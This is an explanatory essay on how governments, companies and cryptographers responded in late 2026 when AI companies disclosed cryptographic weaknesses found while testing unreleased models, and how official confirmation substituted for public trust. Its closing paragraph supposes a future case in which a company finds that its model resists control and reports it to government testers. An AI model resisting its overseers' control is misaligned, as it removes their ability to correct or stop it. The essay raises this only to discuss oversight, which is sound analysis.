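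On 30 November Anthropic published research describing a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but made it somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a backlash from security specialists, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away and that RSA was unaffected.

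Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American ones, issued a much more serious warning without technical evidence. In a joint statement, it and two other US agencies said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate advisory the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

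The two messages sounded contradictory, but both could be true. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why. An organisation is already late if:

years its secrets must stay secret + years needed to replace its encryption > years until someone can break the old encryption

Suppose an attack will become practical in ten years. A ministry that needs four years to change its systems, and whose secrets must then last 25 years, is already 19 years too late. A shop that needs two years to change, and whose customers' card details matter for three years after that, has five years to spare. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, which threatens the ministry far more than the shop. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives a more practical reason to hurry, since new equipment for national security systems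 had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January.

The agencies explained little of this, and many readers were confused. Otto's article for CyberScoop linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which turned out to be unrelated. That mistake could have done harm because the papers cast some doubt on the new standards, and an engineer who thought the papers had prompted the warning might have delayed the change the NSA was asking for.

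### Who acted, and on what evidence

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from the lattice research. He declined to name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said people should not worry about their bank accounts. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

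On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They did not disclose their methods or name any algorithms. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the statement confirmed a Financial Times report from two days earlier.

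The table shows how people's responses varied with what they knew. It also draws on early reactions collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

| Who | Evidence they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings | Brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027 |
| NSA | The companies' disclosures | Told operators of secret networks to speed up at once |
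| NCSC | A classified briefing from its American partner | Confirmed the discovery but kept its existing timetable |
| Cloudflare's chief executive | A private briefing | Told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected |
| Filippo Valsorda, cryptographer | The NSA's public guidance | Inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed |
| Owners of four old Bitcoin wallets | Probably only the public warning | Moved 50 bitcoins each to safer addresses within hours |

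Those with the best evidence reacted in different ways. The companies changed their plans drastically, while the NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said organisations could no longer treat such deadlines as optional. Richard Horne, the agency's head, recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

Valsorda had to infer what he could from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove several methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies, but allowed larger versions of older algorithms as a stopgap. He also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum computing. Matishak and Martin point out, however, that the government had not approved any of the listed methods for secret networks. The NSA might therefore have listed them even if nobody had found a flaw in them.

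Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* quotes a more cautious cryptographer, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London. He listed three possible explanations: an attack that works on ordinary computers, a more efficient quantum attack, or better error correction in quantum machines. He said that no public information made any one more likely. Two days later, the companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, which made better error correction an implausible explanation.

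Other specialists also offered reassurance, based on the same lack of public evidence. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, then said a reliable source had told him that a widely used elliptic curve was broken. Cryptographers can call a curve broken when an attack on it is faster than it should be but still far too slow to use.

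Investors didn't have much information either. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to the news site Bloomingbit, which also cited a Financial Times report that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin was an obvious concern because it relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns the coins, and no bank can reverse a theft. Moving coins to a safer address costs very little compared with losing them, so wallet owners had good reason to do it even if they thought the warning probably didn't apply to them. Panic selling is harder to justify because a seller could lose a lot of money if the danger proved remote.

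### Confirmation in place of public trust

People had several reasons to doubt this warning. It came from AI companies that most of the public distrusts, and the companies kept the evidence secret. The first official body to vouch for it was the NSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that much of the cryptography community regards the agency as a malicious actor, partly because documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed it putting backdoors into hardware and standards. Yet eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day, and within three days two of them announced much earlier deadlines for themselves.

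Part of the explanation is that very few people had to believe the warning. The NSA advises the operators of secret networks, and a handful of companies run much of the internet's infrastructure. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who used reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything. Someone who distrusts Anthropic will probably still install the next update to her phone, whereas a Filipino parent who distrusted the health department could refuse the measles vaccine for her child.

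Official confirmation was also stronger evidence than the companies' word alone. An AI company might exaggerate its model's abilities to impress investors. The NSA has different motives, and its confirmation went partly against its own interest, because better encryption around the world makes its spying harder. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency may have known about the weaknesses for years and gave them up only because others had found them, but he has no evidence for this. Even if the NSA had been dishonest about what it knew, it would still be right about the need to switch.

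The British confirmation was less independent than it looked, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. Before the invasion of Ukraine, by contrast, Britain's own agencies had reached the same conclusion as the Americans. But a mathematical attack is easier to check than a foreign leader's intentions, because a competent team given the method can test it. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, although they didn't specify in their statement whether they had found the same ones.

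The advice was already policy, which helped. Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the change to post-quantum encryption. The same month, according to Gizmodo, the cybersecurity chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned of AI-driven attacks and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Organisations that acted in December were mostly doing sooner what they would have had to do anyway. The American statement also praised the AI companies and the Trump administration, so Republicans could accept it without admitting that critics of either had been right.

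Secrecy still caused problems. NIST (2026) issued a statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian summarises it as expressing confidence in NIST's post-quantum standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring the old ones. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, which left everyone else to work from rumours. He worries that panicked organisations will rush the change and break important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, told people they were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

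A misalignment warning could follow the same route: a company could find that its model resists control and tell the government, and official testers could confirm it privately. Governments could then act even if most voters dismissed the warning as a sales pitch. But in December the government was asking companies to do something most of them supported and could afford. If testers recommended stopping a profitable model, the company would have a strong reason to dispute their findings, and the government might have to publish evidence or win a vote in Congress to enforce the decision. Public trust would then matter more, and so would the testers' reputation, which a misuse disaster might already have damaged.
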